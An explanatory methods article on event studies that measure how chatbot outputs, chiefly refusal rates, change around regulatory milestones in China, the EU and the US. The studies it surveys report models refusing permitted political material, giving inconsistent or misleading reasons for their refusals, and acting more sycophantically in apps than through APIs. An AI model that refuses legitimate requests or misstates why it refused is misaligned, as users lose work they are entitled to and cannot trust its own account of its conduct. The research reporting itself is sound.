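# Event studies of AI model outputs around regulatory milestones

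## What an event study of model outputs can show

An event study of AI model outputs compares an AI system's answers before and after a regulatory milestone and estimates how much of the difference the milestone caused. A *milestone* is a dated step at which a government publishes a draft rule, adopts it, brings its duties into force or starts to enforce them. The outputs are usually a chatbot's replies to a fixed list of prompts. Researchers score the replies for one behaviour at a time, most often *refusal*, which means that the system declines all or part of a request.

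An event study is useful in a common situation, where a rule on chatbots takes effect and, some weeks later, a widely used chatbot declines questions it used to answer. Someone then attributes the change to the rule. The rule may well be the cause, but companies revise their chatbots all the time for reasons unrelated to regulation, so the chatbot might have become more cautious anyway.

### The effect and the number nobody has

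Write Yₜ for the outcome at time t, say the share of prompts that a chatbot refuses in a given week. (A chatbot can answer a prompt on one try and refuse it on the next, so Yₜ is an average over many prompts and several tries at each.) The effect of the event is the difference between two versions of that share:

effect at time t = Yₜ(event) − Yₜ(no event)

Yₜ(event) is the share that the chatbot refuses once the rule has arrived, and anyone with access can measure it. Nobody ever observes the *counterfactual*, Yₜ(no event), which is the share the chatbot would have refused that same week if the rule had not arrived.

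Statisticians call the difficulty the fundamental problem of causal inference, and usually cite Holland's *Statistics and Causal Inference* (1986). A textbook section, *Problem of causal inference*, gives the example of a patient, Joyce, who lives another four years on the standard treatment. Her doctors never find out that she would have died after one year with a new kind of surgery. *Causal Inference in Financial Event Studies* (2025) defines the effect of an event on a company's shares in the same way, as their actual return minus the return they would have had without the event.

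Every event study has to estimate what the outputs would have been without the event, and is only as good as that estimate. Suppose a chatbot refuses 20% of a set of political prompts in the week before a rule takes effect and 35% a month later. If nothing else would have changed the refusal rate, the rule added 15 percentage points. But the same data would also fit a case in which the company had already scheduled a more cautious version for that month, and that version would have refused 30% with or without the rule. In that case, the rule added 5 points.

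An event study also needs to specify what "no event" means. If it examines the day a law passes, the alternative might be that the law failed. If it examines the day the law's duties begin, the alternative is more likely that the law had passed but its duties began later, in which case companies would already have been preparing. Because these comparisons differ, the two studies can reach different results about the same law and both be correct.

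### From a rule to a reply

A law affects what a chatbot writes through the company behind it. The company's staff read the rule or hear from a regulator, decide what, if anything, to do, and may then change part of the system. Researchers can see that change in the chatbot's replies if they ask about the topics it affects.

A chatbot is made up of several pieces of software, and the company can change any of them. The central one is the model, whose *weights* are the numbers, often billions of them, set during training. Changing the weights means training the model further or swapping in a different one, which is usually slow. The *system prompt* is a set of standing instructions that the company puts before every conversation, and an engineer can rewrite it in minutes. *Filters* are separate programs that check the user's prompt or the model's reply and can block either, so a new filter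 can turn an answer into a refusal without any change to the model. *Routing* determines which of several models handles a prompt, so a company can change its chatbot's answers without changing any model, for example by sending political questions to its most cautious one. If the chatbot searches the web before replying, its answers also depend on what the search returns and which sites the company lets it use.

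What a researcher can see depends on which part the company changes. Researchers mostly query models through an application programming interface (API), a channel meant for software developers, so they may miss a filter that exists only in the consumer app. A company can add a filter within a day of a new rule, but a change in training may have to wait for the next model release, where its effects are mixed with those of the release's other changes.

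The chain can also break if a company judges that it already complies, stops offering the chatbot in the country concerned, or changes it only for users there. And a rule can change replies without anyone at the company deciding anything, because news about the rule can turn up in search results and alter the chatbot's answers on the subject. The formula above counts this as an effect of the event, since it would not have happened otherwise. A researcher measuring compliance has to exclude it, for instance by switching search off.

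### Where the method comes from

Event studies began with share prices. MacKinlay (1997), in *Event Studies in Economics and Finance*, traces them to James Dolley, who in 1933 examined 95 stock splits and found that the price rose in 57 cases and fell in 26. That is weak evidence that splits raise prices if the whole market was rising at the time. Over the next few decades, researchers learned to subtract the market's general movement and separate out other events that coincided.

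The study that did most to establish the modern form of the method, by Eugene Fama and colleagues in 1969, was also about stock splits, 940 of them on the New York Stock Exchange between 1927 and 1959. *FFJR*, a textbook chapter that replicates the study (the title is the 1969 authors' initials), explains the procedure. For each share, Fama and colleagues estimated how returns normally moved with the market, and treated the part of the return around the split that market movements didn't explain as the excess return. They counted months from the date the split took effect. The choice of date has been a problem for the method from the start. In a random sample of 52 of the splits, the median gap between announcement and effective date was 44.5 days, so attentive investors would have reacted well before the study's month zero.

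MacKinlay defines the *abnormal return* as the actual return minus the return one would expect without taking the event into account. This is the same subtraction as before, with a forecast in place of the counterfactual. The forecast can be as simple as the share's average past return. His worked example covers 600 earnings announcements by the 30 firms in the Dow Jones index. He estimates each share's normal behaviour from the 250 trading days before the event window, then examines the 41 days around the announcement. He also notes that law and economics scholars use the method to measure how a change in regulation affects a firm's value.

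The design moved from finance into policy evaluation, where the outcome can be anything recorded regularly. *Revisiting Event Study Designs* (2021) describes the usual version, in which different units (states or firms, say) come under a policy at different times and the researcher compares them both with their own past and with one another. This design assumes that the units' outcomes would have moved in parallel without the policy and that none of the units reacted in advance. Miller (2023), in *An Introductory Guide to Event Study Models*, points out that the estimates for the periods before the event work as a kind of placebo test. If they show an effect before a policy that nobody anticipated, something is wrong with the comparison.

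Event studies are harder to apply to chatbots than to shares because a model changes only when its provider chooses to change it. MacKinlay's case for event studies in finance is that prices in a rational market reflect an event immediately, and traders can move a price within minutes of the news. *Identification and Estimation of Causal Effects in High-Frequency Event Studies* (2024) shows that, in a very short window, a causal reading requires background noise to be negligible relative to the policy shock. That is plausible for the half hour around a central bank's announcement, but not for the three months a provider might take to respond to a rule, during which it may also have released a new model and rewritten its system prompt twice.

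Researchers in finance can also average over hundreds of events so that unrelated shocks cancel out. *Causal Inference in Financial Event Studies* treats an estimate for a single firm as a case study, much less stable than the average. A rule on chatbots usually gives researchers one date and a handful of providers to study, so most event studies of model outputs will be case studies in this sense, and their results deserve similar caution.

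### What a single date leaves out

Most published studies of regulation and model outputs, including Pan and Xu's study of Chinese models, are *cross-sections*, meaning that they compare outputs at one point in time rather than before and after a change. A careful recent example is *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) by the Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews Meta's decisions about content on its platforms. The Board wanted to know whether national laws against criticising the authorities affect what models will write.

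In March 2026, the study put seven requests to ten models from six providers: Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI. Two requests were for critical material (a protest flyer and a satirical limerick), three were for a yes-or-no opinion, and two involved violence. Each request named one of four targets, such as the head of state or the government as a whole, in one of ten jurisdictions. Five of these (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) actively enforce laws against criticising authority, while the other five (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the UK and the US) have no such laws or hardly enforce them. Repeating each combination five times gave 14,000 queries, of which 13,524 produced a usable response.

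All the queries were in English and came from an Australian internet address, through Google's and Microsoft's cloud services, with those services' optional filters off. The result therefore mostly reflects the models themselves, and the study would not have detected a filter in a consumer app.

The models refused 14% of requests for critical material about the permissive jurisdictions and 34% of those about the restrictive ones. *Chilling Political Dissent* (Calvert, 2026) highlights the figure for China, 45%. In a regression that accounts for differences between models, jurisdictions and targets, the odds of refusal were 8.63 times as high for the restrictive group. With only ten jurisdictions, this estimate is imprecise (confidence interval 2.75 to 27.10). The models refused 41% of requests for opinions in both groups. They also refused more than 90% of requests involving violence wherever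 the target was, which left little room for a gap.

The models behind the average also differ widely. Claude Sonnet 4 refused 16% of the critical requests about permissive jurisdictions and 59% of those about restrictive ones. Llama 4 Maverick refused 0% and 30%, and Grok 4 Fast refused none in either group. The figures for individual Gemini, DeepSeek and GPT models are less reliable because the Oversight Board gives conflicting ones. Its table on Taiwan implies a rate of about 4% for Gemini 3 Pro across the permissive jurisdictions, but its text gives 1% for that model and 4% for DeepSeek-R1. Some labels seem to have been swapped.

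The test cannot show whether the laws caused the gap, as the Oversight Board acknowledges. The 14% and 34% are refusal rates for different subjects on the same date, with all the laws in place throughout. Measuring the effect of Thailand's law would require the refusal rate for Thailand without that law. Chile's rate is a poor substitute because English-language text about the two countries differs in amount and tone, and protest is more dangerous in one than in the other. The Board suggests that the gap may come from biases that models absorb from training data, side effects of the later training that shapes a model's behaviour, and companies' own policy choices under pressure from governments, but it cannot determine how much each contributes.

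Its own data suggest that local law does not fully explain the refusals. Taiwan has strong protections for speech but had the fifth-highest refusal rate of the ten jurisdictions. Claude Sonnet 4 refused 47.5% of the critical requests about Taiwan, compared with 7.5% for the other permissive jurisdictions. Turkey prosecutes people for insulting the authorities, yet Llama 4 Maverick produced every flyer against President Erdoğan that the testers requested.

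The models' stated reasons are little help in explaining why they refuse a request, and the Oversight Board warns that such explanations are unreliable. Claude Sonnet 4 declined to make a flyer against Xi Jinping on the ground that it could not criticise any political leader in a protest context, then made one against Donald Trump five times out of five. Gemini 3 Pro cited lèse-majesté law when it declined to make a flyer against the king of Thailand, but that is weak evidence that the law caused the refusal.

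A law could lead to the refusals even if no government ever spoke to a company. If a law makes protest dangerous, and a company trains its model to steer users away from danger, the model may well refuse to help with the flyer. When models advised against protesting a restrictive government, 57% of their rationales mentioned risk, compared with 12% for permissive governments. This is consistent with such an indirect effect but doesn't prove it, because the rationales are no more trustworthy here than elsewhere.

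To turn this test into an event study, someone would have to run the same prompts before and after one of the ten jurisdictions changed its law or first applied it to AI companies. The opinion requests might then serve as *control prompts*, prompts that the change gives a company no reason to treat differently. If refusals of the control prompts rose too, a general shift towards caution would be the more likely explanation.

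### Three claims that are easy to run together

The claim that a rule changed a chatbot usually combines three claims, each of which needs its own evidence. To show that *outputs changed*, researchers need two comparable measurements, one before the date and one after. To show that *outputs changed at the event*, they need a series of measurements close enough together to date the change, because a difference between January and July could have arisen on any day in between. To show that *outputs changed because of the event*, they need a defensible estimate of what the outputs would have been without it, and some reason to rule out whatever else happened around then.

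The causal claim can be true when the others look false. A provider that complied three months early changed its outputs because of the rule, but a chart of its refusals will be flat at the official date. A rule can even have an effect when outputs never change. Suppose a company had been making its chatbot more willing to discuss politics, so that refusals were on course to fall from 20% to 10%, and it dropped the plan because of the rule. Refusals stay at 20%, which is ten percentage points higher than they would have been without the rule.

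## Choosing the event and fixing its date

A regulation has several dates, and each affects a provider differently. A provider learns what the regulator wants when a draft is published, though the wording may still change. It learns the final wording and the deadline when the final text is published. It usually learns nothing new on the day the duties begin, because that date has been public for weeks or years, but from then on it can break the law. Enforcement may start later still, and only then can the provider be penalized.

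Researchers should take each date from the official document. The Library of Congress, in *China* (2023), dates China's rules on generative AI to 10 July 2023, the day the regulators signed them. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, did not make them public until 13 July, when it posted them on its website. This three-day difference can matter if outputs are collected daily, though it matters little if they are collected monthly.

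### Exposure

A study also needs to establish *exposure*, meaning how much the rule could affect the outputs the researcher measures. Exposure is high if the rule binds the provider for the product the researcher queries, the rule concerns the behaviour under study, and the system's earlier answers did not meet the rule's requirements.

The choice of prompts matters as much as the choice of system. Suppose a rule raises a chatbot's refusal rate from 30% to 70% on the questions the rule covers. If 40 of a researcher's 100 prompts are covered, the overall refusal rate rises by 16 percentage points. If those 40 are among 1,000 prompts, it rises by only 1.6 points, which ordinary variation between runs could easily hide.

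Predicting a rule's effect starts with reading the legal text to establish whom it binds, which answers it could change, and in which direction. The rules in China, the EU and the US lead to very different predictions.

### China's Interim Measures

China's rules regulate what a chatbot may write, so they give researchers the clearest prediction. The main dates are:

- 11 April 2023: the CAC publishes a draft for comment.
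- 13 July 2023: the CAC publishes the final text, which six other regulators have co-signed.
- 15 August 2023: the Interim Measures take effect.
- 29 February 2024: a national standards committee publishes TC260-003, a technical document with tests for generative AI services.
- 1 September 2025: rules on labelling AI-generated content take effect.
- 1 November 2025: a national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, takes effect and covers much the same ground as TC260-003.

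The official Chinese text, *生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法* (Cyberspace Administration of China, 2023), also shows that the agency approved the Measures internally on 23 May, seven weeks before publishing them. Companies in close contact with the regulator may have known roughly what was coming.

The final text, the Cyberspace Administration of China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), was milder than the draft. Han Kun Law Offices (2023), a Chinese law firm, describes it as more tolerant of immature services. The draft required generated content to be true and accurate, whereas Article 4 of the final text only requires providers to take effective measures to improve accuracy and reliability. The final text also dropped the draft's three-month deadline for retraining a model that had produced forbidden content.

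If companies had been preparing for the draft, the news on 13 July was that the rules would be looser than they had expected. A study that uses this date might therefore find that refusals fell, even if the Measures as a whole increased them.

The Measures apply to anyone who uses generative AI to offer content to the public in mainland China. Han Kun Law Offices' article-by-article comparison, *《生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法》与征求意见稿对比* (2023), shows that the draft also mentioned research and development. The final Article 2 exempts companies, universities and other bodies that develop or use the technology without offering it to the mainland public. Article 22 counts companies that offer their service through an API as providers, so a researcher who uses a Chinese company's API may still be querying a product the Measures cover.

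The Measures also cover foreign services that reach users in China, and Article 20 allows the CAC to have non-compliant ones blocked. A foreign company that doesn't serve China has no duty to comply, so its models are candidates for *control models*, which the rule barely reaches or doesn't reach at all. Chinese models with downloadable weights are harder to classify. Someone who runs one on a computer in Canada isn't offering a service in China, but the weights may still reflect training that the developer did for its domestic chatbot.

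Article 4 determines which answers should change. It requires respect for "core socialist values" and forbids content that incites subversion of state power, endangers national security, harms the country's image or promotes separatism. It also covers terrorism, violence, obscenity, discrimination and false information. Exposed chatbots should therefore refuse more questions about Chinese politics, or answer more of them by *reframing*, which means replacing or slanting the content. A count of refusals would miss reframing. Article 4 gives no reason to expect a change in answers about cooking or algebra.

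Article 17 complicates the choice of date because it requires services that can shape public opinion or mobilise people to undergo a security assessment and file details of their algorithms with the authorities. Each provider therefore has its own date, the day it completes this procedure, in addition to the shared date of 15 August. If a chatbot opened to the public only after its provider completed the procedure, it has no earlier public version for comparison.

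TC260-003 makes the prediction more precise because it sets numerical targets. A provider needs a bank of at least 500 questions that its model should refuse, and the model must refuse at least 95% of them. It needs another bank of at least 500 questions that the model should answer, and the model may refuse no more than 5% of those. The second bank must include questions about China's political system, history and national heroes, so a provider can't meet both targets by blocking everything that mentions politics. The standard should therefore raise refusals on forbidden subjects, lower them on permitted ones and increase reframing on questions near the boundary between the two. These changes could cancel out in a count of total refusals.

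The labelling rules should not change what an answer says, because they only require providers to mark AI-generated text, images, audio and video. Researchers should remove labels before scoring answers and record them separately. Labels also help researchers check whether the API differs from the consumer app. If a label appears in the app but not in API replies, the API may also lack other changes made for Chinese law, such as filters.

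The CAC's 2025 enforcement campaign is another possible event. It might have changed the behaviour of companies that had treated the 2023 duties as a formality.

### The EU's duties for general-purpose models

The EU AI Act, Regulation 2024/1689, reaches more of the world's large providers than China's Measures but has much less to do with what a chatbot writes. Its duties for *general-purpose AI models*, which can perform a wide range of tasks and include the models behind chatbots, have the following calendar:

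- 1 August 2024: the Act enters into force.
- 10 July 2025: the European Commission publishes a voluntary code of practice that providers can use to demonstrate compliance.
- 2 August 2025: the duties begin for newly released models.
- 2 August 2026: the Commission gains the power to enforce them, including by fines.
- 2 August 2027: models that were on the EU market before 2 August 2025 must comply.

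The Act applies to any company that places such a model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. Almost every well-known chatbot runs on a model the Act covers, so researchers have few models to use as controls.

Most of the duties concern paperwork. Under Article 53, a provider must keep technical documentation for the authorities, give information to companies that build on its model, adopt a policy for respecting EU copyright law and publish a summary of its training content. A provider can write the documentation and the summary without changing the model's answers. The copyright policy mainly affects what the provider collects for training, so any effect on answers would appear only in a later model and would probably be hard to see even there.

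Article 55 adds duties for providers of models with *systemic risk*. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations of computation. Providers must test these models, including by trying to make them misbehave. They must also reduce any systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft.

Reducing risk can change answers, but only on a narrow set of subjects. The code of practice focuses on weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of human control over AI. A provider might respond by refusing more requests for help with pathogens or malware. The largest providers already had such safeguards before August 2025, so the predicted change is small even on these subjects. Signatories to the code's copyright chapter also commit to safeguards against replies that reproduce protected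 training text. Researchers could test for this with prompts that ask for long passages from recent novels, though several companies were already blocking such requests.

The Act should change answers to ordinary questions very little, if at all. If a chatbot's political answers are the same in September 2025 as in July, that is not evidence that its provider ignored the Act. A large difference is more likely to come from a new model than from the Act. OpenAI, for example, released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, five days after the duties began.

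Exposure can differ between two models from the same company. GPT-5 reached the market after 2 August 2025, so the duties applied to it from the start, whereas OpenAI's older models have until August 2027 to comply. A study that assigns one date to all of OpenAI's models would mix exposed models with models that don't yet have to comply.

Since enforcement began on 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand information, evaluate a model itself, require a provider to take measures and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. This changed providers' incentives but not their duties, so a company that had done the minimum might do more, but on the same narrow subjects.

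The EU amended the Act shortly before that date through the Digital Omnibus. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), the Omnibus took effect on 27 July 2026 and moved the duties for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, to December 2027 and August 2028. It did not change the dates for general-purpose models. It also bans AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material from 2 December 2026. For studying image generators that still accept such requests, this date is a much better event than any of the general-purpose dates, because the ban applies to the output itself.

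### US procurement and the FTC's proposal

The US government has taken aim at political bias in chatbots, but mostly through its own purchasing. The relevant dates are:

- 23 July 2025: President Trump signs Executive Order 14319 on "woke AI".
- 11 December 2025: the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office, issues guidance to agencies.
- 11 March 2026: the deadline for agencies to update their procurement policies.
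- 7 July 2026: the Federal Register prints a proposed policy statement on AI accuracy by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer protection agency.
- 28 September 2026: the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for much of the government, issues a final contract clause.
- 19 October 2026: the GSA clause takes effect.

The order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, published in the Federal Register in 2025, directs agencies to buy only large language models developed under two principles. Under "truth-seeking", a model should answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty. Under "ideological neutrality", it should not slant its answers in favour of what the order calls dogmas, such as diversity, equity and inclusion. Developers must not deliberately build in partisan judgements unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

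The order's examples suggest what to measure. In one, a model changed the race or sex of historical figures in images. In another, a model refused to make images celebrating the achievements of white people but made them for other groups. A suitable outcome would be the difference in refusals between prompts that are identical except for the group or party named. If the order works as intended, this difference should shrink. Answers to factual questions should also contain fewer lectures about bias, though a scoring rule for that is harder to write.

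A provider can satisfy much of this without changing any of its model's answers. The order lets providers meet the neutrality principle's transparency requirement by disclosing the system prompt, specifications or evaluations. The Office of Management and Budget's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) requires agencies to request, at a minimum, the acceptable use policy, a description of the model or system, user guides and a way to report biased outputs. Agencies can ask for more when the planned use calls for it, including bias test results and any changes the provider made to comply with another government's regulations.

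The official deadlines are a poor guide to when contracts changed. The order gave OMB 120 days, until 20 November 2025, to issue its memo, but the memo came out three weeks later. It applies to solicitations that agencies issue after 11 December. Agencies should also amend existing contracts where practicable, at the latest before extending them, so two providers with similar models could come under the terms months apart. The Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026), a letter that implements the memo for the department's purchases, is dated 8 May 2026, about eight weeks after the March deadline.

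The terms also changed. GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), a draft the agency released in March, repeated both principles and added that a system must not refuse government requests because of the provider's "discretionary policies". It did not require providers to retrain the model, so they would have had to comply through system prompts and filters. We would then expect fewer refusals in the government's version of a chatbot and no change in other versions.

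GSA revised the draft in June and again in September. According to FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, the text no longer contains the ban on partisan judgements or most of the references to the "unbiased AI principles". Contractors must instead make "reasonable efforts" to have the model prioritise accuracy and objectivity. A prediction about political slant derived from the March text would therefore be the wrong one to test in October. However, the order and the OMB memo still contain the neutrality principle, so agencies can't ignore it even though GSA's clause omits it.

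The final clause is also narrower. Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026) explains that it applies only if the language model is a "material feature" of the purchase and government data goes directly into the model or comes out of it. The effective date of 19 October does not mark a clean start, because contracting officers may use the clause earlier. MeriTalk's *GSA’s New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect* reports that GSA will change its many standing contracts through updated solicitations and mass modifications.

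All these terms apply to what agencies buy. The order says the government should be "hesitant to regulate" how AI models work in the private market. The terms therefore affect a public chatbot only through what it shares with the version sold to the government. A researcher testing the public version will see a change if the provider retrains one model for all its customers, but not if it complies by writing a separate system prompt for agencies.

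Vendors' incentives are also hard to judge from outside. The order makes vendors liable for the cost of removing a non-compliant model if an agency ends the contract, and GSA's final clause caps that cost at 25% of the affected order. For a company with far larger revenue elsewhere, avoiding this cost may not justify retraining a model. It might worry more about losing the government's favour, but that worry doesn't start on a particular contract date.

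The FTC's proposal is the only US text in this group aimed directly at consumer chatbots. The FTC (2026) argues that a company may be deceiving consumers if it distorts its system's outputs to serve undisclosed ideological aims. Arnold & Porter (2026), a law firm, explains that the agency would pursue such cases under its existing power over unfair or deceptive practices. Because the proposal concerns undisclosed aims, a company could respond by changing its chatbot's answers or by telling users how it shapes them. A study should therefore track the company's published descriptions of its chatbot as well as the replies.

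The proposal could also affect outputs by weakening state law. The FTC cites Colorado's AI Act as a law that appears to push companies to alter outputs, and under the proposed statement, federal rules would override such laws where the two conflict. Any provider that had adjusted its system for Colorado might then reverse the change.

The effect may be weak because the statement is still a proposal. The public comment period ended on 31 July 2026, and PYMNTS's *The FTC Is Coming for AI’s Honesty Problem* notes that the agency has neither finalised the statement nor developed a test to tell deliberate steering from an honest error. But EFF (2026), a digital rights group, warns that the statement's vagueness would invite improper informal pressure on AI developers. If so, outputs might shift without a final policy or any enforcement case, and July 2026 would be a reasonable date to test.

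### Writing down the prediction

The table summarises these readings. Its expected strengths are judgements based on the legal texts, and a researcher who knows a provider better might reasonably choose others.

| Milestone | Exposed systems | Predicted outcome | Expected strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| China's draft, 11 April 2023 | Chatbots open to the public in mainland China, or about to open | More refusals and reframing on Chinese politics | Moderate |
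| China's Measures take effect, 15 August 2023 | Public services in mainland China | More refusals and reframing on Chinese politics | Strong, but possibly before the date |
| TC260-003, 29 February 2024 | Chinese services that need a security assessment | More refusals on forbidden subjects, fewer on permitted ones, more reframing | Strong |
| China's labelling rules, 1 September 2025 | Public services in mainland China | Labels on generated content, with answers otherwise unchanged | Strong for labels, none for answers |
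| EU general-purpose duties begin, 2 August 2025 | Models released in the EU from that date | Slightly more refusals on weapons and cyberattacks, less copying of protected text | Weak, and close to zero for ordinary answers |
| EU enforcement begins, 2 August 2026 | Mainly models released in the EU since August 2025 | The same narrow changes | Weak |
| US executive order, 23 July 2025 | Models sold to federal agencies | Smaller gaps between paired political prompts | Moderate for government versions, weak for public ones |
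| OMB memo, 11 December 2025 | Models under new or amended federal contracts | More documentation, perhaps smaller gaps between paired prompts | Weak for answers |
| FTC proposal, 7 July 2026 | Consumer chatbots in the US | More disclosure of deliberate steering, perhaps less steering | Weak |
| GSA clause takes effect, 19 October 2026 | Models under GSA contracts that meet the clause's conditions | More accurate factual answers and more admitted uncertainty | Weak |

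Researchers should write down the date and the prediction before they examine the outputs. Otherwise they could easily find a change first and then pick the milestone that seems to explain it. China's Measures alone have at least five possible dates, from the draft to a provider's own filing. Testing five dates against four outcomes takes 20 tests. If the tests are independent and each has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. Real tests on the same chatbot overlap, so the exact chance will differ, but there is still a risk of false alarms.

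The written plan should name the official text, the date, the length of the period before and after it, the exposed systems, the prompts and the scoring rule. It should also state the direction of the expected change and the smallest change that would count as support for the prediction. The researcher should post the plan on a public registry with a time stamp. For a future date, such as 2 August 2027 in the EU, the researcher can do all this and collect the first outputs well in advance. For a past event, such as August 2023, the researcher has probably already read about how the chatbots behaved. The plan is still worth writing before anyone scores the archived answers, but it should list what the researcher already knew.

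## Building a series of outputs that can be compared over time

An event study needs an *outcome series*, which is a set of repeated measurements of one behaviour using the same prompts and scoring rule. If the measuring procedure changes near the milestone, the series can show a jump that the regulation did not cause.

*Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election* (Cen, Ilyas and colleagues, 2025) has a design worth copying. The researchers sent over 12,000 questions to 12 models almost every day from 23 July to 12 November 2024. This cost $33,482, on top of $11,300 in credits from OpenAI and Google. The study is useful here mainly for its method, because the models are now old (GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were among the newest) and the event was an election.

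### Prompts

Cen and colleagues wrote 573 questions by hand and asked each in 22 ways, once plainly and 21 times with an addition such as "I am a Democrat" or "Explain your reasoning". They added 32 questions from standard tests of maths, general knowledge and medicine. The questions fall into three types:

- *Endogenous* questions (158) have answers that the campaign should not alter, such as a candidate's voting record before 2024.
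- *Exogenous* questions (415) have answers that the campaign could alter, such as who will win.
- *Baseline* questions (the 32 from standard tests) have nothing to do with the election.

Comparing the types of question helps show whether answers changed because of the model or because of events in the world. If a chatbot with web search starts answering exogenous questions differently while its other answers stay the same, the news is the most likely cause. If its endogenous answers change too, the company has probably changed the system, because the facts behind those answers are the same as before. The company may have released a new model if the baseline answers also change, or changed only how the system handles elections if they don't.

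The same division works for a regulation. For China's Interim Measures, an endogenous question might be what happened in Tiananmen Square in 1989, and an exogenous one might be what the government's current economic policy is. Algebra questions would be the baseline and could serve as control prompts. The Tiananmen question is the most useful for estimating the Measures' effect, since any change in the answer must come from the system or its sources, not new facts.

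The list of prompts should stay fixed. When Joe Biden left the race, Cen and colleagues added questions about Kamala Harris but kept the ones about him to continue the series. Researchers who add prompts partway through should analyse them separately.

Researchers also need prompts whose refusal rates can rise or fall. If a model already refuses a prompt every time, a new rule can't raise the refusal rate for that prompt. The refusal rate is more likely to shift after a small change in policy if the model only sometimes refuses the prompt, but it is also noisier. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, put 876 harmful prompts to small open models, 20 times each. For Llama 3.1 8B, 89% of the copyright prompts produced unstable decisions, compared with none of the self-harm prompts.

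A short pilot can help researchers find prompts near the boundary between answering and refusing, but they should not reuse the pilot's replies as the "before" measurement. If they keep only prompts that the model answered in the pilot, some of those answers will have been due to chance, and the refusal rate will rise in the next round even if nothing has changed. They should collect fresh replies once they have settled the list of prompts.

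### Access route, language and location

Cen and colleagues queried models through APIs. They also wanted to test consumer chatbots, but in 2024 most had tight usage limits, and it was hard to stop earlier chats from affecting later answers.

The choice matters because an app and an API can behave differently under the same model name. Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, ran nine tests on seven ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini systems, sending each question to both routes within seconds. Accuracy was 3.4 percentage points higher through the API on average. The researchers then tried to reproduce the apps by adding system prompts that had circulated publicly, but the average size of the gap barely moved, from 6.5 points to 6.4. (These figures are larger because they ignore the gap's direction, and they cover only five systems.)

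A constant gap between API and web scores would do little harm to an event study, because it cancels out when researchers subtract the "before" figure from the "after" figure. But the gap can change. *Opaque Epistemic Mediation* (2026) scored how far models endorsed a pseudo-scientific claim. In November 2025, Grok 4.1 Fast scored 74.8 through the API and 71.7 on the web. In a later round, the API score was still about 75 but the web scores had fallen to zero, a change that a study tracking only the API would have missed.

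The direction of the gap between app and API also depends on the model and the behaviour. Klem and Peters (2026), in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, found that apps were generally more sycophantic than APIs. But when given the same quarrel from each side, DeepSeek cleared both parties of blame in 82.3% of cases through the API and 43% in the app.

For regulated content, the most important difference between a model's web version and its API is often a filter. AI Forensics' *(S)elected Moderation* reported that the election safeguards in Gemini's web version were missing from its API. Developers can also switch off most of the Gemini API's safety filters, so Noels, Bied and colleagues (2025), in *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About*, ran their prompts once with those filters off and once with the default settings to approximate what ordinary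 users see.

It is best to collect outputs from the product the rule covers. For a rule on public chatbots, that usually means querying the app, and ideally the API as well. Apps are slower to query than APIs, and their terms of service may forbid automation. Wang and colleagues limited themselves to 150 queries every three hours. At that pace, running 200 prompts five times each would take about 20 hours.

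Language and location affect the results too. AI Forensics found that Microsoft's Copilot blocked or deflected 90% of English prompts about EU elections but only 28% of German ones. *There is No War in Ba Sing Se* (Lipphardt, Ali and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models with sensitive queries from 12 locations in 13 languages and found that moderation varied substantially by location. A series on China's Measures should therefore include Chinese-language prompts sent from mainland China. The researcher should translate the prompts once and keep that translation throughout, because revising it, even to improve it, could change the answers.

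### Settings and frequency

Researchers who use an API choose between a *snapshot*, which is a fixed, dated version of a model, and an *alias*, which is a name that the provider can point to a newer version at any time. Cen and colleagues used aliases for OpenAI and Google but snapshots for Claude 3 Haiku and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. An alias is closer to what customers get, so it can reflect changes a provider makes in response to a rule. A snapshot should stay the same, so running one alongside the alias helps reveal faults in the measuring procedure. Researchers should log the exact version with every reply, because a version change can coincide with a regulatory milestone. In *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025), one series switches from GPT-4.1 to GPT-5 in August 2025, the month the EU's duties for general-purpose AI models began.

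*Temperature* is a setting that controls how much randomness goes into a model's choice of words. Cen and colleagues set it to zero, which should make replies nearly repeatable, but they still saw small, irregular fluctuations that they couldn't explain. Larsen also found variation in refusals. Depending on the model, 5% to 12% of prompts received different labels across five runs at temperature zero, and 13% to 24% did at temperature 1. Some of this variation came from the model that did the labelling.

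Many systems don't let researchers set the temperature. Klem and Peters couldn't set it in the apps, or for ChatGPT-5.3 even through the API. Researchers can instead ask each question several times in separate conversations. Klem and Peters asked each question three times in the apps, and Wang and colleagues asked five times through both the apps and the API. In Larsen's test of Llama 3.1 8B at a temperature of 1, a single reply matched the majority label only 90.3% of the time.

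Limits on reply length can create false changes in the series. To save money, Cen and colleagues cut replies off after 128 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). Models with web search often used them all restating the question and never reached an answer. In mid-October the answers of GPT-4o with search appeared to shift abruptly, probably because more of them were incomplete. It is safer to let replies finish, or at least to mark the ones that didn't.

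Cen and colleagues measured almost every day, so they could date abrupt shifts to 3 September, 24 September and 2 October. A monthly series could not have separated them. They asked the baseline questions only once a week because of their budget, but for an event study it's better to run control prompts on the same days as the other prompts. If refusals jump on a Tuesday and the controls aren't run until Friday, nobody can tell whether the control responses changed at the same time.

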